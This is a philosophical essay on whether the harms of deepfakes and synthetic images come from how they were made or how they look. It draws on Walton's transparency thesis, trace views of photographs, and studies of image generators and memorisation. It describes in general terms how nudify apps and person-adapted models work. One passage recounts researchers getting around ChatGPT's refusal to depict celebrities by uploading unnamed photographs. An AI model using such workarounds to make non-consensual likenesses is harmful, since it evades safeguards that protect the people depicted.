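# Do the harms of synthetic images depend on how they were made or on how they look?

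## The question and eight test images

A synthetic image is a picture that software generated, wholly or in part, rather than one a camera recorded from the scene it shows. Some synthetic images are deepfakes, which are realistic pictures, videos or recordings of a real person doing or saying something they did not do or say on that occasion. People make deepfakes for films, satire, fraud and, very often, pornography that the person shown never agreed to. Almost everyone objects to some of these uses, but people agree much less about what makes the picture itself objectionable. One answer is its causal origin, the chain of causes that produced it, including any real person, photograph or event it came from. The other is its appearance, because it passes for a photograph or because viewers can tell who is in it.

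Two pictures show the same woman undressing in a rented flat. Someone took the first with a hidden camera. A man who has never been inside the flat generated the second on his computer, and by chance it matches the first pixel for pixel. Does she have the same complaint about both? They look the same to anyone who receives them, and either would cause her the same trouble at work if it reached her employer. But only the first picture involved someone spying on her.

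Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, describes a related pair. A pornographic actor performs a scene and agrees to its release. Someone then has a body double re-enact the scene frame by frame and uses software to put the actor's face on the double. Viewers cannot tell the copy from the original, and the copy shows only what the actor did and agreed to release. If the actor objects to the copy, the complaint is more likely about how it was made, since the copy can hardly reveal a secret.

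### Four ways to make a picture of a person

An image file is a long list of numbers. Millière calculates in *Deep Learning and Synthetic Audiovisual Media* that a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels takes 786,432 of them, three for each pixel. Almost any list picked at random looks like static, and only a tiny fraction of possible lists look like real scenes. Engineers train an image generator on a very large number of pictures until it captures the patterns those lists share and can produce new lists with the same patterns. Many generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture is left. Because the training pictures come with captions, a written description (a prompt) can steer the process towards a dog, a street or a particular face.

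Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024), in *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, use the term "indexical sufficiency" for a model's ability to produce a specific person's likeness from what it learned in training. If a model lacks this ability, the user has to supply the likeness.

The oldest method is to edit a photograph. The user marks a region and the software fills it with new content that fits the surroundings. "Nudify" apps replace the clothes with an invented body. The model needs no other information about the person, because the face is already in the photograph. In January 2026 the White House posted a realistic picture of the civil rights lawyer Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears after her arrest. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House version added the tears to a photograph the Homeland Security Secretary's account had already posted. Levy Armstrong responded by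 releasing her own video of the arrest, according to an earlier story in Fortune (2026).

Some editing tools replace more of a photograph than they seem to, because they rebuild the whole image inside the model and then alter the rebuilt version. Millière shows a photograph of Bertrand Russell edited this way. The man is still plainly Russell, but his pipe has vanished and no part of the original photograph remains.

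A user can also adapt a model to one person by taking a general model whose files are public and training it further on photographs of her, usually with a technique such as DreamBooth or LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The user can then write prompts that place her in scenes that were never photographed. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study of models that people share online, found that many makers reported using as few as 20 photographs. Because so few can be enough, people can make these models of private individuals as well as famous ones. According to one video tutorial, the training takes 15 minutes on a machine with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory.

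A name may be enough for a famous person, since the training data already hold many captioned photographs of them. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated how many a model needs. They took 400 celebrities and 400 politicians and counted each one's pictures in the training data of three versions of Stable Diffusion, an openly available generator. They generated 1,000 images of each person and scored how closely these resembled the real photographs. The models began to imitate a person at between 200 and 600 pictures, a range that also includes the results of a parallel test on painting styles. Retraining a model with more or fewer pictures of the same person would have cost too much, so they compared different people within one model. The estimate therefore assumes that 300 photographs of one politician teach a model about as much as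 300 of another. The models are also now old.

Finally, a user can ask for a face without saying whose. The model then uses patterns from many faces, and the result usually shows a person who does not exist.

In practice, people mix these methods. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) wanted pictures of celebrities for *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, but ChatGPT refused to work from names. So they uploaded a photograph of each celebrity without the name and asked for a new picture of the same person in a different pose. The photograph guided the result, but ChatGPT reused no part of it.

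### Two senses of appearance, three of origin

"Appearance" can refer to two properties. An image is perceptually indistinguishable when an ordinary viewer cannot tell it from a photograph by looking. It is recognisable when viewers can identify a particular real person in it. An image can have either property without the other. A newspaper caricature of a president is recognisable, though nobody would mistake it for a photograph, while a convincing portrait of an invented man looks like a photograph but shows no real person.

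How often viewers can tell generated images from real ones depends on the viewer and the test. Kramer and colleagues showed 115 people a mix of real and generated celebrity portraits, and the participants judged 52% correctly, no better than chance. Knowing the celebrity's face well did not help them spot the generated portraits. When other participants could compare each portrait with two labelled photographs of the same celebrity, accuracy rose only to 58%. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) found 54% accuracy on a set of deliberately difficult pictures.

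In *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) report a much better human score. Their 1,667 adults were right 85% of the time, with accuracy ranging from about 88% for people in their twenties to about 66% for those in their sixties. Part of the gap may exist because Kim and colleagues gave their viewers practice with feedback, while Kramer and colleagues adjusted the colour and blur of the generated pictures to match the real ones. On the same portraits as Kim and colleagues' viewers, the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol did better still, scoring 92.8%. Claude Fable 5 identified every generated face but also called 23% of the real photographs fake.

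An image can also look like a photograph without deceiving anyone. In *Deepfakes*, a survey of the philosophical literature, Cavedon-Taylor warns against tying deepfakes too closely to deception. A generated picture looks just as photographic with an honest caption as without one, but a viewer who reads the caption isn't deceived.

Recognisability also varies with the audience. Benn (2025) asks in *Deepfakes, Pornography, and Consent* to whom a person must be identifiable, since some pictures identify us only to people who know us well. A person can also be recognisable without a visible face. Bariach and colleagues describe how a man sued the rapper Cardi B, saying that her album cover showed his back tattoos on a model whose face is out of view. The court left the jury to decide whether he was identifiable enough.

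"Origin" is even less precise and can mean three things. The first is that light from the subject formed the image, as in any photograph. Kendall Walton starts from this link in his transparency thesis, which holds that we literally see things through photographs of them. The second is that someone used photographs of the subject as material for a new picture. The third is that a real act took place to make the image, as when a photographer has someone pose or, in the worst cases, abuses them.

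People easily confuse an act with the recording of it. Benn distinguishes them with the example of a spy camera that films a couple having sex in a holiday let. The couple's complaint is about the filming, since nothing is wrong with the sex. Conversely, it is often permissible to photograph a war crime, even though the act is wrong. In Kirkpatrick's copied scene, all three kinds of origin are distinct. The light came from the double's body and the double really performed the act, while the actor contributed only a face, taken from existing recordings.

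The extent to which an image uses a photograph as material can also vary. Benn imagines someone taking a single pixel from your photograph to set the skin colour of a figure in a pornographic image. She thinks the link between the photograph and the image may then be too weak for your consent to matter, but leaves open how strong it would have to be.

### Harm, wrong and ground

A harm sets back someone's interests, such as her job, her safety or her peace of mind. A wrong breaches what others owe her. The two usually occur together, but either can occur alone. A baker who opens a better shop across the road harms the old baker but doesn't wrong him. Kirkpatrick illustrates a wrong without harm with an example from the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein, in which a trespasser walks into your house while you are out, damages nothing and leaves. He has wronged you, even if you are no worse off.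 Philosophers call this a bare wronging, and a deepfake that its maker shows to nobody may be another example.

The ground of a harm or wrong is the feature that makes the image harm or wrong someone, as opposed to features that merely accompany it. In another of Kirkpatrick's cases, you owe a man £50, and before you can pay, he steals your chequebook, forges your signature and pays himself exactly £50. He was due that amount, so your complaint is that he signed in your name. Every forged cheque also has ink on it, but the ink merely accompanies the wrong.

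Ordinary deepfakes are poor evidence about what makes a synthetic image harmful or wrong, because they are both made from photographs of a real person and look like photographs of that person. Either feature could be responsible. Telling which one matters takes cases that have one without the other, and even these need careful interpretation. The two features may matter only in combination. Benn, for example, holds that recognisability in a deepfake counts because the picture derives from real photographs of the person. What makes a picture harmful may also differ from what makes it wrong, so a case that settles what harms the woman in the flat may not settle what wrongs her.

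### The eight images

For a fair comparison, all eight images should show the same thing, such as an adult undressing alone in a room. "She" is the same woman in every image except the image of no one. A "yes" under "passes for a photograph" means that a typical adult who saw the picture on a phone would think it was a photograph.

| Test image | How it came about | Causal link to her | Passes for a photograph | Recognisable |
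|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret photograph | A hidden camera records her | Yes: light from her, during a real act | Yes | Yes |
| Edited photograph | Software alters an ordinary photograph so that she appears undressed | Yes: part of the photograph remains | Yes | Yes |
| Image made from a name alone | A user types her name into a generator | Indirect: photographs of her in the training data | Yes | Yes |
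| Chance lookalike | A user asks for an invented woman, and the result looks just like her | None | Yes | Yes |
| Photorealistic painting by hand | A painter works from photographs of her | Yes: through the painter's eye and hand | Yes | Yes |
| Recognisable cartoon made from a photograph | Software turns a photograph of her into a drawing | Yes: her photograph is the material | No | Yes |
| Unrecognisable image made from someone's photograph | Software starts from her photograph and changes it until nobody could know her | Yes: her photograph is the material | Yes | No |
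| Image of no one | A user asks for an invented woman, and the result resembles nobody in particular | None to any one person | Yes | No |

Some of these entries rest on assumptions. The chance lookalike is due to chance only if the training data held no pictures of her. Benn takes a purer case from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which an ant crawling over sand happens to trace a recognisable Winston Churchill. The resemblance in celebrity lawsuits can be hard to attribute to chance. When the singer Ariana Grande sued the clothing company Forever 21, she complained about a model who had a similar face and also wore similar clothes and hair. The entry for the image of no one rests on the assumption that the generator has not memorised a training picture and returned a near copy of a real face, as generators can. The entry for the image made from a name alone is "indirect" because philosophers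 can dispute whether a link that runs through training data is the kind that matters.

The secret photograph and the chance lookalike can look exactly the same despite their very different origins. The edited photograph and the cartoon both show the woman's face and both use her photograph, but the cartoon doesn't look like a photograph. The unrecognisable image and the image of no one may be impossible to tell apart, though only the first began with a real woman's picture. Other pairs differ in more than one way. The image made from a name alone differs from the chance lookalike both in its link to the woman's photographs and in the user's intent, since the person who typed her name was trying to show her.

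Even the secret photograph is less simple than its row in the table suggests. Millière points out that many phones now run each shot through software that brightens it, removes noise and fills in fine detail, using patterns learned from other people's photographs. If the hidden camera is a recent phone, some of the detail in her picture comes from those patterns rather than from her.

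## What links a photograph to its subject

A phone may fill in part of a secret photograph with detail learned from other people's pictures, but the result is still a photograph of the woman in the flat and nobody else. Philosophers disagree about what makes it a photograph of her and what it gives its viewers. The boldest and most discussed answer is the transparency thesis, which Walton set out in *Transparent Pictures* (1984).

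In *Looking Again through Photographs*, Walton (1986) writes that he occasionally sees his great-grandfather, who died before Walton was born, when he looks at photographs of him. Walton thinks a photograph is an aid to vision, like a mirror or a microscope. A microscope shows us things too small for the naked eye, and a photograph shows us things that are far away or long past. Cohen and Meskin, in *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, quote a passage in which Walton rules out two milder readings, that we feel as if the dead relative were in the room and that a photograph is a good substitute for the relative.

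### Walton's two conditions

The argument starts from ordinary seeing. To see a cup, you need a visual experience that the cup causes. Hardly anyone disputes this condition, but it isn't sufficient. If a friend tells you about a party and you picture it, the party helped cause what you picture, but you haven't seen the party. Walton's next premise is that the object must cause the experience mechanically, in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs about the object. The party affected what you pictured only through what your friend noticed and believed.

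A camera links the subject to the image mechanically, as seeing requires, since light from the subject forms the image whatever the photographer thinks is there. The subject of a painting affects the canvas only through what the painter thinks it looks like. Walton therefore concludes that we see people through photographs but not through paintings. Magnus (2023), in *Generative AI and photographic transparency*, points out a gap in this argument. Walton says that a mechanical link is part of what seeing requires, so a photograph could have that part and lack another. Most of Walton's critics have tried to identify the missing part.

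"Mechanical" is a vague word, as Walton himself came to think. In later work that Magnus quotes, he replaced it with a test of counterfactual dependence. An image passes if it would have looked different had its subject looked different, even with the beliefs of the maker and everyone else unchanged.

Suppose a photographer and a painter both face a woman in a green scarf. The photographer takes her picture, while the painter goes home and paints her from memory. Both mistakenly believe the scarf was blue. The photograph still shows a green scarf, but the painting shows a blue one. If the scarf had been grey and both had still believed it was blue, the photograph would have shown grey but the painting would have been the same, so only the photograph passes the test.

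A painter with a perfect memory fails too. This painter gets the scarf's green right and would have painted it grey if it had been grey, so the painting does depend on the scarf. Cohen and Meskin grant that realistic paintings can depend on their subjects. But if the scarf had been grey and the painter had still believed it was green, the painting would have shown it as green. Let S be how the subject looks, B what the maker believes about it, and I the image. A photograph is roughly I = f(S, B), because the photographer's beliefs affect where the camera points, but the subject also affects the image directly. A painting is I = g(B), where B depends on S if the painter is competent. Changing S while holding B fixed can change the photograph but not the painting.

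This is why a photograph can show something that nobody noticed at the time. Walton's examples are stray chickens, facial warts and dirty dishes. Copies can also preserve the dependence. Magnus gives the example of a daguerreotype (an early photograph on a metal plate) of the young Abraham Lincoln. Someone photographed the plate, and a nineteenth-century magazine printed a reproduction of that photograph. Magnus argues that if we can see Lincoln in the plate, we can see him in a digital scan of the magazine page. The same reasoning covers digital cameras, because each pixel depends on the light the lens collects. In *Seeing Through Photographs*, Mizrahi (2021) defends transparency in full and argues that photographs share all the essential properties of transparent materials.

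The dependence test is too broad on its own. The philosopher Edwin Martin objected that a footprint and a seismograph's record of an earthquake are just as mechanical as a photograph, yet we obviously don't see the foot or the earthquake through them. Walton replied that several of Martin's examples would count against photographs only if they also counted against perception in general.

Walton had already found a similar problem. He imagined a machine that takes in light and prints a description of the scene in front of it. The printout doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs about the scene, but someone who reads it doesn't see the scene. As Magnus recounts it, the difference lies in the mistakes we are likely to make. A reader can easily confuse a house with a hearse or a cat with a cot, because the words are alike. Someone who looks at the scene, or at a picture of it, is more likely to mistake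 the house for a barn or the cat for a puppy. Walton's second condition is that our mistakes about what an image shows must follow visual similarities between things. Paintings meet this condition but fail the dependence test, and the printout does the reverse. Magnus applies the condition to images generated from written prompts. It may also rule out the footprint, since footprints can lead us to confuse two people who wear the same boots, however different their faces are.

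To be a photograph of something, an image must be caused by it in the right way. *Negative Images* (Pettersson, 2013) adapts a case in which a cat knocks a camera off a shelf, light leaks in, and the film ends up by chance with a perfect picture of the cat. The cat caused the image, but few people would call it a photograph of the cat. Pettersson proposes that a photograph must vary both with what its subject is like and with where the camera is in relation to it. The leaked picture would have been the same if the cat had been fatter or the camera closer. The artist Sherrie Levine photographed Walker Evans's photographs of America in the Depression. Her pictures would have looked different if Evans's subjects had, but moving her camera would not have changed the angle on those people, so Pettersson counts her pictures as photographs of photographs. Likewise, a photograph of a screen showing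 the secret picture is a photograph of a picture, although the woman's appearance still affects how it looks.

### Where is the person in the photograph?

Gregory Currie and Noël Carroll, two philosophers who write about film, held that we see a thing only if we can place it in the space around us. When you see a cup, you normally see roughly where it is. You can't tell from a photograph of Lincoln where he is in relation to you, so on their view you don't see him when you look at it.

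Walton replied with an example. Suppose you see a carnation through a long series of mirrors, without knowing how many there are or how they are angled. You have no idea where the flower is, yet it seems that you see it, since everyone in the debate agrees that we see things in mirrors. In his second version, the carnation is right in front of you, but you suspect that there are mirrors around, so you still can't say where it is, and it still seems that you see it. Currie was willing to say that the viewer in the first case doesn't see the flower. That is hard to accept, because the viewer is only confused about where the flower is.

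Cohen and Meskin think Walton is right that seeing doesn't require beliefs about location, because someone can lose those beliefs through doubt or confusion and still see the flower. They ask instead whether the process of looking carries information about location, even if the viewer doesn't use it. In their example, a thermometer carries information about the room it hangs in, because its reading would have been different if that room had been colder, but not about a second room that happens to be the same temperature.

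Mirrors meet this standard, even a long series of them, because moving the carnation would change the reflection. Photographs don't, because if you carry a photograph of your grandmother across the room, the picture stays the same even though her position relative to you changes. Cohen and Meskin accept that live video fails for the same reason, even when a single cable connects the camera to one screen. With a longer cable, the screen could have been twenty feet away and shown the same picture.

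The result for live video is hard to accept, since a parent watching a baby monitor would ordinarily say they see the baby. Moon (2018), in *Some Photographic Images Are Transparent*, also finds an ambiguity in the test. When you move in front of a mirror, the image changes in one sense, but in another only your view of it does. Moon prefers to ask whether we see the object in real time, which separates a live feed from an old snapshot. Yetter Chappell (2018) denies that seeing requires being able to locate the object, which helps Walton, but also denies that it matters whether beliefs are part of the causal chain. If the second denial is right, Walton loses his reason for excluding paintings.

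Part of this dispute is about the word "see". Walton complained that his critics were laying down rules about language, and Magnus is unsure whether the ordinary word covers looking at photographs. Both think the important point is that looking at a photograph resembles ordinary seeing in a way that looking at a painting doesn't. Cohen and Meskin agree that nobody should argue over the word, but they think Walton plays down a real difference between photographs and mirrors.

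### Accounts without transparency

Most of Walton's critics accept that a photograph is causally linked to its subject but deny that we see the subject through it. Roger Scruton had sharply distinguished photographs from paintings before Walton wrote. Pettersson quotes him as saying that a painting's relation to its subject is intentional, while the photographic relation is "merely causal". A painting is of whatever the painter meant to paint, while an ideal photograph is of whatever was in front of the camera. Scruton concluded that photography can't be a representational art, because a purely causal process doesn't express a thought about its subject.

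Currie proposes instead that a photograph is a trace, an image that carries the mark of its subject independently of what its maker believed. Footprints and death masks are also traces. A painting is closer to testimony, since it records what somebody took the subject to be like. As Phillips notes, Currie denies that photographs give us perceptual access to the things in them. He therefore accepts the fact about dependence that Walton started from but rejects Walton's conclusion. The trace view also accounts for Martin's footprints, which are traces even though nobody sees through them.

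Cohen and Meskin argue that photographs are special because they carry information about how things look without carrying information about where those things are. Most sources of visual information work only when we are suitably placed. A mirror shows you a carnation only if you, the mirror and the flower are correctly positioned, whereas a photograph shows it to you anywhere. An accurate portrait can do this too, so Cohen and Meskin explain our greater trust in photographs by what viewers believe about kinds of picture. People recognise a photograph as a photograph and assume that photographs in general are informative. They recognise an accurate portrait only as a portrait, and they know that portraits can flatter. Illustrations in bird guides are an exception, because birdwatchers recognise them as a kind and trust them. Cohen and Meskin accept that the special standing of photographs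 as evidence therefore depends partly on history and habit.

Hopkins, in *Factive Pictorial Experience*, looks for a firmer link than habit between a photograph and its subject. All pictures let us see things in them, as when we look at some marks and see a dog in a park. Hopkins calls this pictorial experience. He calls a state of mind factive if being in it guarantees that things are as it represents them. Perceiving that a bus is full is factive, because if the bus turns out to be half empty, you only seemed to perceive that it was full. Hopkins claims that film photography gives us factive pictorial experience when every stage of the process works as it should, so that what we see in the photograph is how things were.

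Many photographs mislead. Too much light washes out the colours, and an airbrush can remove a disgraced official from a balcony. Hopkins answers that each case breaks the standards of the photographic process itself, such as how much light should reach the film. We can state those standards without mentioning accuracy. If we couldn't, saying that photographs are accurate when the process works properly would only mean that they are accurate when they are accurate. Court artists have no comparable standards. We can only tell them to draw what they see, and they can do that and still get the picture wrong, because they may be colour-blind or mistake a woman for a man.

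The phone in the flat is a problem for this account. Many digital cameras record only one of three colours at each point on the sensor and calculate the other two from neighbouring points. The calculation doesn't involve anyone's beliefs, but it can be wrong even when the camera works perfectly, so Hopkins concedes that our experience of these pictures isn't factive about colour. By the same reasoning, a phone that fills in skin texture from learned patterns gives no guarantee about her skin, though it may still give one about where she was standing. The link between a photograph and its subject can therefore hold for some features and fail for others.

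None of these accounts gives the photographer a large role. Phillips discusses Scott Walden's claim that the optical and chemical process keeps the maker's mental states out of the picture, and questions how independent of the mind photographs are. Phillips, Dominic Lopes and Diarmuid Costello belong to a newer group of theorists who separate the moment when light reaches the film or sensor from the making of a visible image. Someone has to develop, print or process what the light has left before there is a picture to look at, and these theorists count the choices made at that stage as part of photography rather than interference with it. This brings photographs closer to paintings but keeps the causal link, because light from the subject must still have reached the camera. It also makes it harder to say how much editing a photograph can take before it becomes some other kind of picture.

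### The blurred snapshot

Cohen and Meskin begin their paper with a remark by the painter Gerhard Richter. He says that only a photograph truly conveys information, even if it is so faulty that we can barely identify the subject, and that a painting of a murder interests nobody while a photograph of one fascinates everyone. He is surely wrong about paintings, but many people will recognise the feeling. Suppose a man owns a fine portrait of his late mother and a blurred snapshot in which she is half turned away. The portrait is the better guide to what she looked like, but he might well save the snapshot instead if the house caught fire.

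Visual information can't explain his choice, because the portrait has more of it. Hopkins has a better explanation. He thinks photographs feel intimate because we take them to be guaranteed to show how things were, and he compares this with memory. You may be unsure whether you remember a scene from a childhood holiday or imagined it after hearing about it. If you decide that it is a memory, you feel closer to the holiday, even if you already believed that the image was accurate. Similarly, the experience changes when we learn that a supposed photograph is a very realistic painting. But the snapshot is blurred, so by Hopkins's own standards something went wrong when it was taken, and it guarantees very little about her face. He could reply that it still guarantees that she was there. That seems true, but then the son cares more about the mark she left than about accuracy, which is already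 the trace view.

Atencia-Linares (2017), in *Dando Sentido a las Ideas de Walton sobre Fotografía y Representación Pictórica*, also denies that we literally see a photograph's subject, but argues that photographs resemble perception in having particular content. When you see your mother, your experience is of her and not of anyone who looks like her, and the same is true of a photograph. This helps explain why a better likeness of somebody else would be no use to the son.

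Walton's explanation of the son's attachment is the simplest. If Walton is right, the son sees his mother through the snapshot, though badly. But people also treasure a lock of a dead parent's hair or a letter in the parent's handwriting, and they don't see the parent through those. The attachment seems to be of the same kind, so the trace view can explain it without any claim about seeing.

Feeling in contact with a photograph's subject doesn't prove that there was any contact. Warburton, in *The photographs worth far more than a thousand words*, describes how the "spirit photographer" William Mumler made a picture of Lincoln's widow with her husband's ghost resting his hands on her shoulders. If the picture made her feel closer to him, she was mistaken about what it was, because no ghost had stood in front of the camera. Warburton thinks the real power of photographs is symbolic. That may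 be true of a famous press photograph that has come to stand for a whole war, but it fits a family snapshot less well, since the picture means nothing to outsiders.

### What contact could matter for

If someone secretly replaced the snapshot with a perfect painted copy, the son would lose something he cares about, even if he never noticed. So contact can matter to the person who looks. It can also matter to the person in the picture, who may not want strangers to have that contact. Benn uses this idea in her argument about consent.

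How much this contact matters to the woman in the flat depends on what kind of contact it is. If Walton is right, everyone who opens the file literally sees her undress. The man who hid the camera spied on her once, and each new viewer spies on her again, perhaps years later. That would directly explain why looking at the picture wrongs her, in addition to the wrong of filming her. It would also mean that nobody can wrong her in this way with the picture that resembles her by chance, since nobody sees her through it.

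Most philosophers who have written about transparency reject it, however, and the trace view is easier to defend. If transparency is false, people who look at the secret photograph don't literally see her, so seeing her can't be the wrong they do. This may weaken her complaint less than it seems to. By Cohen and Meskin's test, a man who watches her on a live feed from the next flat doesn't see her either, but no one would think him innocent for that reason. He learns in real time what she looks like undressed, through a camera she never agreed to, and people who watch the recording learn the same thing later. Her complaint against them can rest on what they learn and how they learn it, whether or not they literally see her.

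The trace view also preserves the difference between the two pictures. The secret photograph is a trace of her and the chance lookalike isn't, however exactly they match, just as the thermometer carries no information about a second room at the same temperature. But whether a picture is a trace doesn't always correspond to how disturbing people find it. The photorealistic painting is not a trace of her, because her appearance affects it only through what the painter believes. The cartoon that software makes from her photograph probably is a trace, because if her nose had been longer, the software would have drawn it longer, whatever anybody believed. So if the wrong is using a trace of her without permission, the cartoon involves this wrong and the far more convincing painting doesn't, unless the painter's use of her photographs also counts.

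A picture doesn't wrong a person just because it is a trace of her. She leaves footprints on the beach and her image on a shop's security camera, and usually nobody wrongs her by looking at either. Anyone who thinks the harm depends on a picture's causal origin therefore has to explain why she should have a say over some traces of herself and not others. That explanation will have to mention how people obtained the traces, what they show or what people do with them.

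## Whether a generated image still depends on a real person

A cartoon that software draws from a woman's photograph is probably a trace of her, but the case is less clear when the user only types her name. If she is famous, the software still produces her face. Magnus argues that a picture made this way has the same mechanical link to its subject that Walton found in photographs. He dislikes this conclusion and spends much of the paper trying to avoid it.

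Magnus asked Stable Diffusion for a historically accurate portrait of Abraham Lincoln in a funny hat, and the face it generated was roughly Lincoln's. That face depended on Lincoln's real one because the model learned from photographs of him. If Lincoln had lost his nose as a boy, the photographs would have shown it, and the generated nose would probably look different too. Magnus's beliefs about the face had no effect, since the same prompt would have produced the same picture even if he had thought Lincoln had a snub nose. The picture therefore passes Walton's dependence test.

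The hat doesn't undermine the argument. If you paste a hat from one photograph onto a photograph of Lincoln, Walton would say that viewers see Lincoln and see a hat, but don't see Lincoln wearing it. The length of the chain doesn't matter either, just as it didn't for the reprinted daguerreotype.

### Magnus's four replies

An image can depict something and also have the mechanical link to it, as many photographs do. So the reply that the picture merely depicts Lincoln, as the head on a penny does, doesn't rule out a mechanical link to him.

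Another reply is that users' own idea of Lincoln gradually shapes the result, because they often generate several pictures, pick the best and feed it back in with a new prompt. Magnus answers that he kept the first picture he got. Choosing may not matter much anyway, since a photographer who takes two hundred frames and prints one also chooses. The engineers who built the model influenced the picture through their beliefs about algorithms and data, but their beliefs about Lincoln played no more part than Magnus's did.

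Someone might instead deny that the picture depends on how Lincoln looked, because no pixel in it corresponds to a point on his face at a particular time, and the training data probably include paintings of him. Magnus thinks the example of the missing nose is enough to show that the picture does depend on how he looked. As for the paintings, someone could train a generator on photographs alone, and it would still be odd to say that we see Lincoln in its pictures.

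The reply Magnus accepts is that the model connects Lincoln's name with his face only because its training pictures came with captions, and the user has to type something to get the face back. Mistakes with words don't follow visual similarities, so they break Walton's second condition. When Magnus asked for "Ehbruham Lynkon" in a funny hat, the result looked little like Lincoln, though the hat was easier to see. In an earlier blog post, *AI can’t let me see Karl Marx* (2022), he describes asking another generator, Midjourney, for "Karl Marks". He got a street scene, a jar of ointment, a bird on a door knob and a scruffy man in glasses, most of which nobody would confuse with Marx by sight. Magnus concludes that generated images are less transparent than photographs, because they are open to verbal mistakes as well as visual ones.

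This reply is less decisive than he thinks. A newspaper's picture library also files its photographs by name. An editor who misspells "Lincoln" may be sent a picture of somebody else, but the photographs filed under the correct spelling are still of Lincoln. The mistake only affects which picture the editor finds.

Magnus could answer that captions matter more in a generator than in a library, because the model uses them to build the face. Verma and colleagues found that when a caption mentions a particular person or painting style, the picture shows that person or style only about 60% of the time. Some pictures captioned with the name of Tom Cruise's mother, for example, don't show her. Other people's faces can therefore affect the face that a model links to a name, and so can spelling. Verma and colleagues counted only 172 training pictures of the actor Thandiwe Newton under that name,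 which should have been too few for a good imitation, yet the model imitated her much better than it imitated other celebrities with similar counts. They traced this to another 12,177 pictures under the spelling "Thandie", which the model treats as almost the same name. A model might give a private woman the face of a film star whose name is one letter away from hers, and that would be a verbal mistake about what the picture shows.

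So the reply has some force against pictures made from names, but very little against pictures made from photographs. Someone who uploads a woman's photograph and asks for the same person in a new pose doesn't have to name her. If the photograph is dark, the new picture may look more like her sister, but it won't show an unrelated object. The generator might still misread a request for an orange dress and draw fruit, but that mistake wouldn't be about her face. Models adapted to one person fall somewhere in between. The user typically types an invented word to produce the person's face, and a misspelling may produce someone else, but the word works much like a file name because it is attached only to that person's photographs.

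If Walton's two conditions were enough for seeing, we would see a woman's face through a picture generated from her photograph. Millière considers a similar case, a video in which software has put Tom Cruise's face on another actor, and says that viewers don't quite see Cruise. But he thinks the video isn't completely opaque either, because the software took Cruise's features from genuine photographs, so the face reflects his real features whatever the maker of the video thought he looked like. On the trace view, the simplest description is that the face is a trace of Cruise and the rest of the body is a trace of the other actor.

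### What would have been different?

The dependence test can be applied to every way of making a picture. Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, describe generation as a causal chain that runs from the sources of the training pictures, through the model, to the output. With one addition for photographs that the user supplies, it can be written as

I = G(θ(D), x, p, ε)

Here D is the training pictures, θ is the set of numbers the model learns from them, x is any photograph the user supplies, p is the prompt, and ε is the random noise that generation starts from. A woman's appearance can affect the image I through x, if the user supplies her photograph, or through D, if the training pictures include her. The test is whether the image would change if she had looked different but the prompt and the noise were the same. The noise has to stay the same because new noise would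 change the image anyway.

Magnus asks only about a face, but the woman in the flat is undressing, so it helps to ask about more than her face. Her nose could have been longer, she could have had a scar that her clothes normally hide, or she could have gone out that evening and never undressed in the flat.

| Picture | If her nose had been longer | If she had a hidden scar | If she had gone out |
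|---|---|---|---|
| Secret photograph | Longer nose | Scar visible | No such picture |
| Edited photograph | Longer nose | No change | No change |
| New picture generated from her photograph | Longer nose, perhaps inexactly | No change | No change |
| Picture from a model adapted to her | Longer nose | No change, unless the training photographs show the scar | No change |
| Her name alone, if she is famous | Probably a longer nose | No change, unless many published pictures show the scar | No change |
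| Her name alone, if she is not famous | No visible change | No change | No change |
| Invented woman | Little or no change | Little or no change | No change |

The edited photograph is near the top because her real face is still in it. But a "nudify" app generates the body from the surrounding picture and from patterns it learned from other people's bodies. Her broad shoulders may carry over, but a scar the app has no information about can't. The body, which she would most want to keep private, is therefore the part of the picture that depends on her least. Millière mentions an older example, a composite portrait from 1860 that put Lincoln's head on the body of the politician John Calhoun, and so didn't show Lincoln's own figure.

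An image generated from a person's name depends on that person only if the training data contain enough pictures of her. Verma and colleagues found that models needed fewer pictures to start imitating politicians than celebrities, and they suspect this is because more of the politicians' pictures show them alone. In the oldest model they tested, imitation began at 234 pictures for politicians and 364 for celebrities. One celebrity, Cacee Cobb, appeared in 706 pictures but was alone in only six, and the model imitated her badly. If the woman in the flat is a private person with a few dozen pictures online, typing her name will probably produce a stranger, who would have looked the same even if the woman's face had been different.

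A picture can also depend on someone in ways that nobody can see. An unrecognisable image made from a woman's photograph may keep her pose and the light on her cheek, so it may depend on her more than a recognisable picture generated from her name does. The dependence is weakest in Benn's figure, which takes only its skin colour from you, from a single pixel of your photograph.

### How much one photograph matters

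A generator sometimes reproduces one of its training pictures almost unchanged, and the output then depends on that picture about as closely as a photocopy does on its original. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the early studies. In 2022, Somepalli and colleagues showed that Stable Diffusion could replicate training content directly. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues generated large numbers of pictures and searched them for near duplicates. They also recovered 1,280 training pictures from models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, but this required the training set itself and several models trained on different parts of it.

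In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) trained small diffusion models on different numbers of CIFAR-10 pictures and generated 500 images from each to measure how copying changes with the size of the training set. They counted an image as a copy if its distance from a training picture was within a quarter of the typical distance between a real picture and its nearest neighbour. The model with 200 training pictures produced 401 copies, and the one with 500 produced 103. With 1,000 training pictures, copying almost stopped, though training one of these models three times as long brought the count back to 24. Models trained on 2,000 or more pictures produced no copies.

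These results suggest that a model adapted using 20 photographs of one woman might sometimes reproduce one of them. The comparison is loose, however, because an adapted model starts from a general model that was already trained on a huge number of other pictures.

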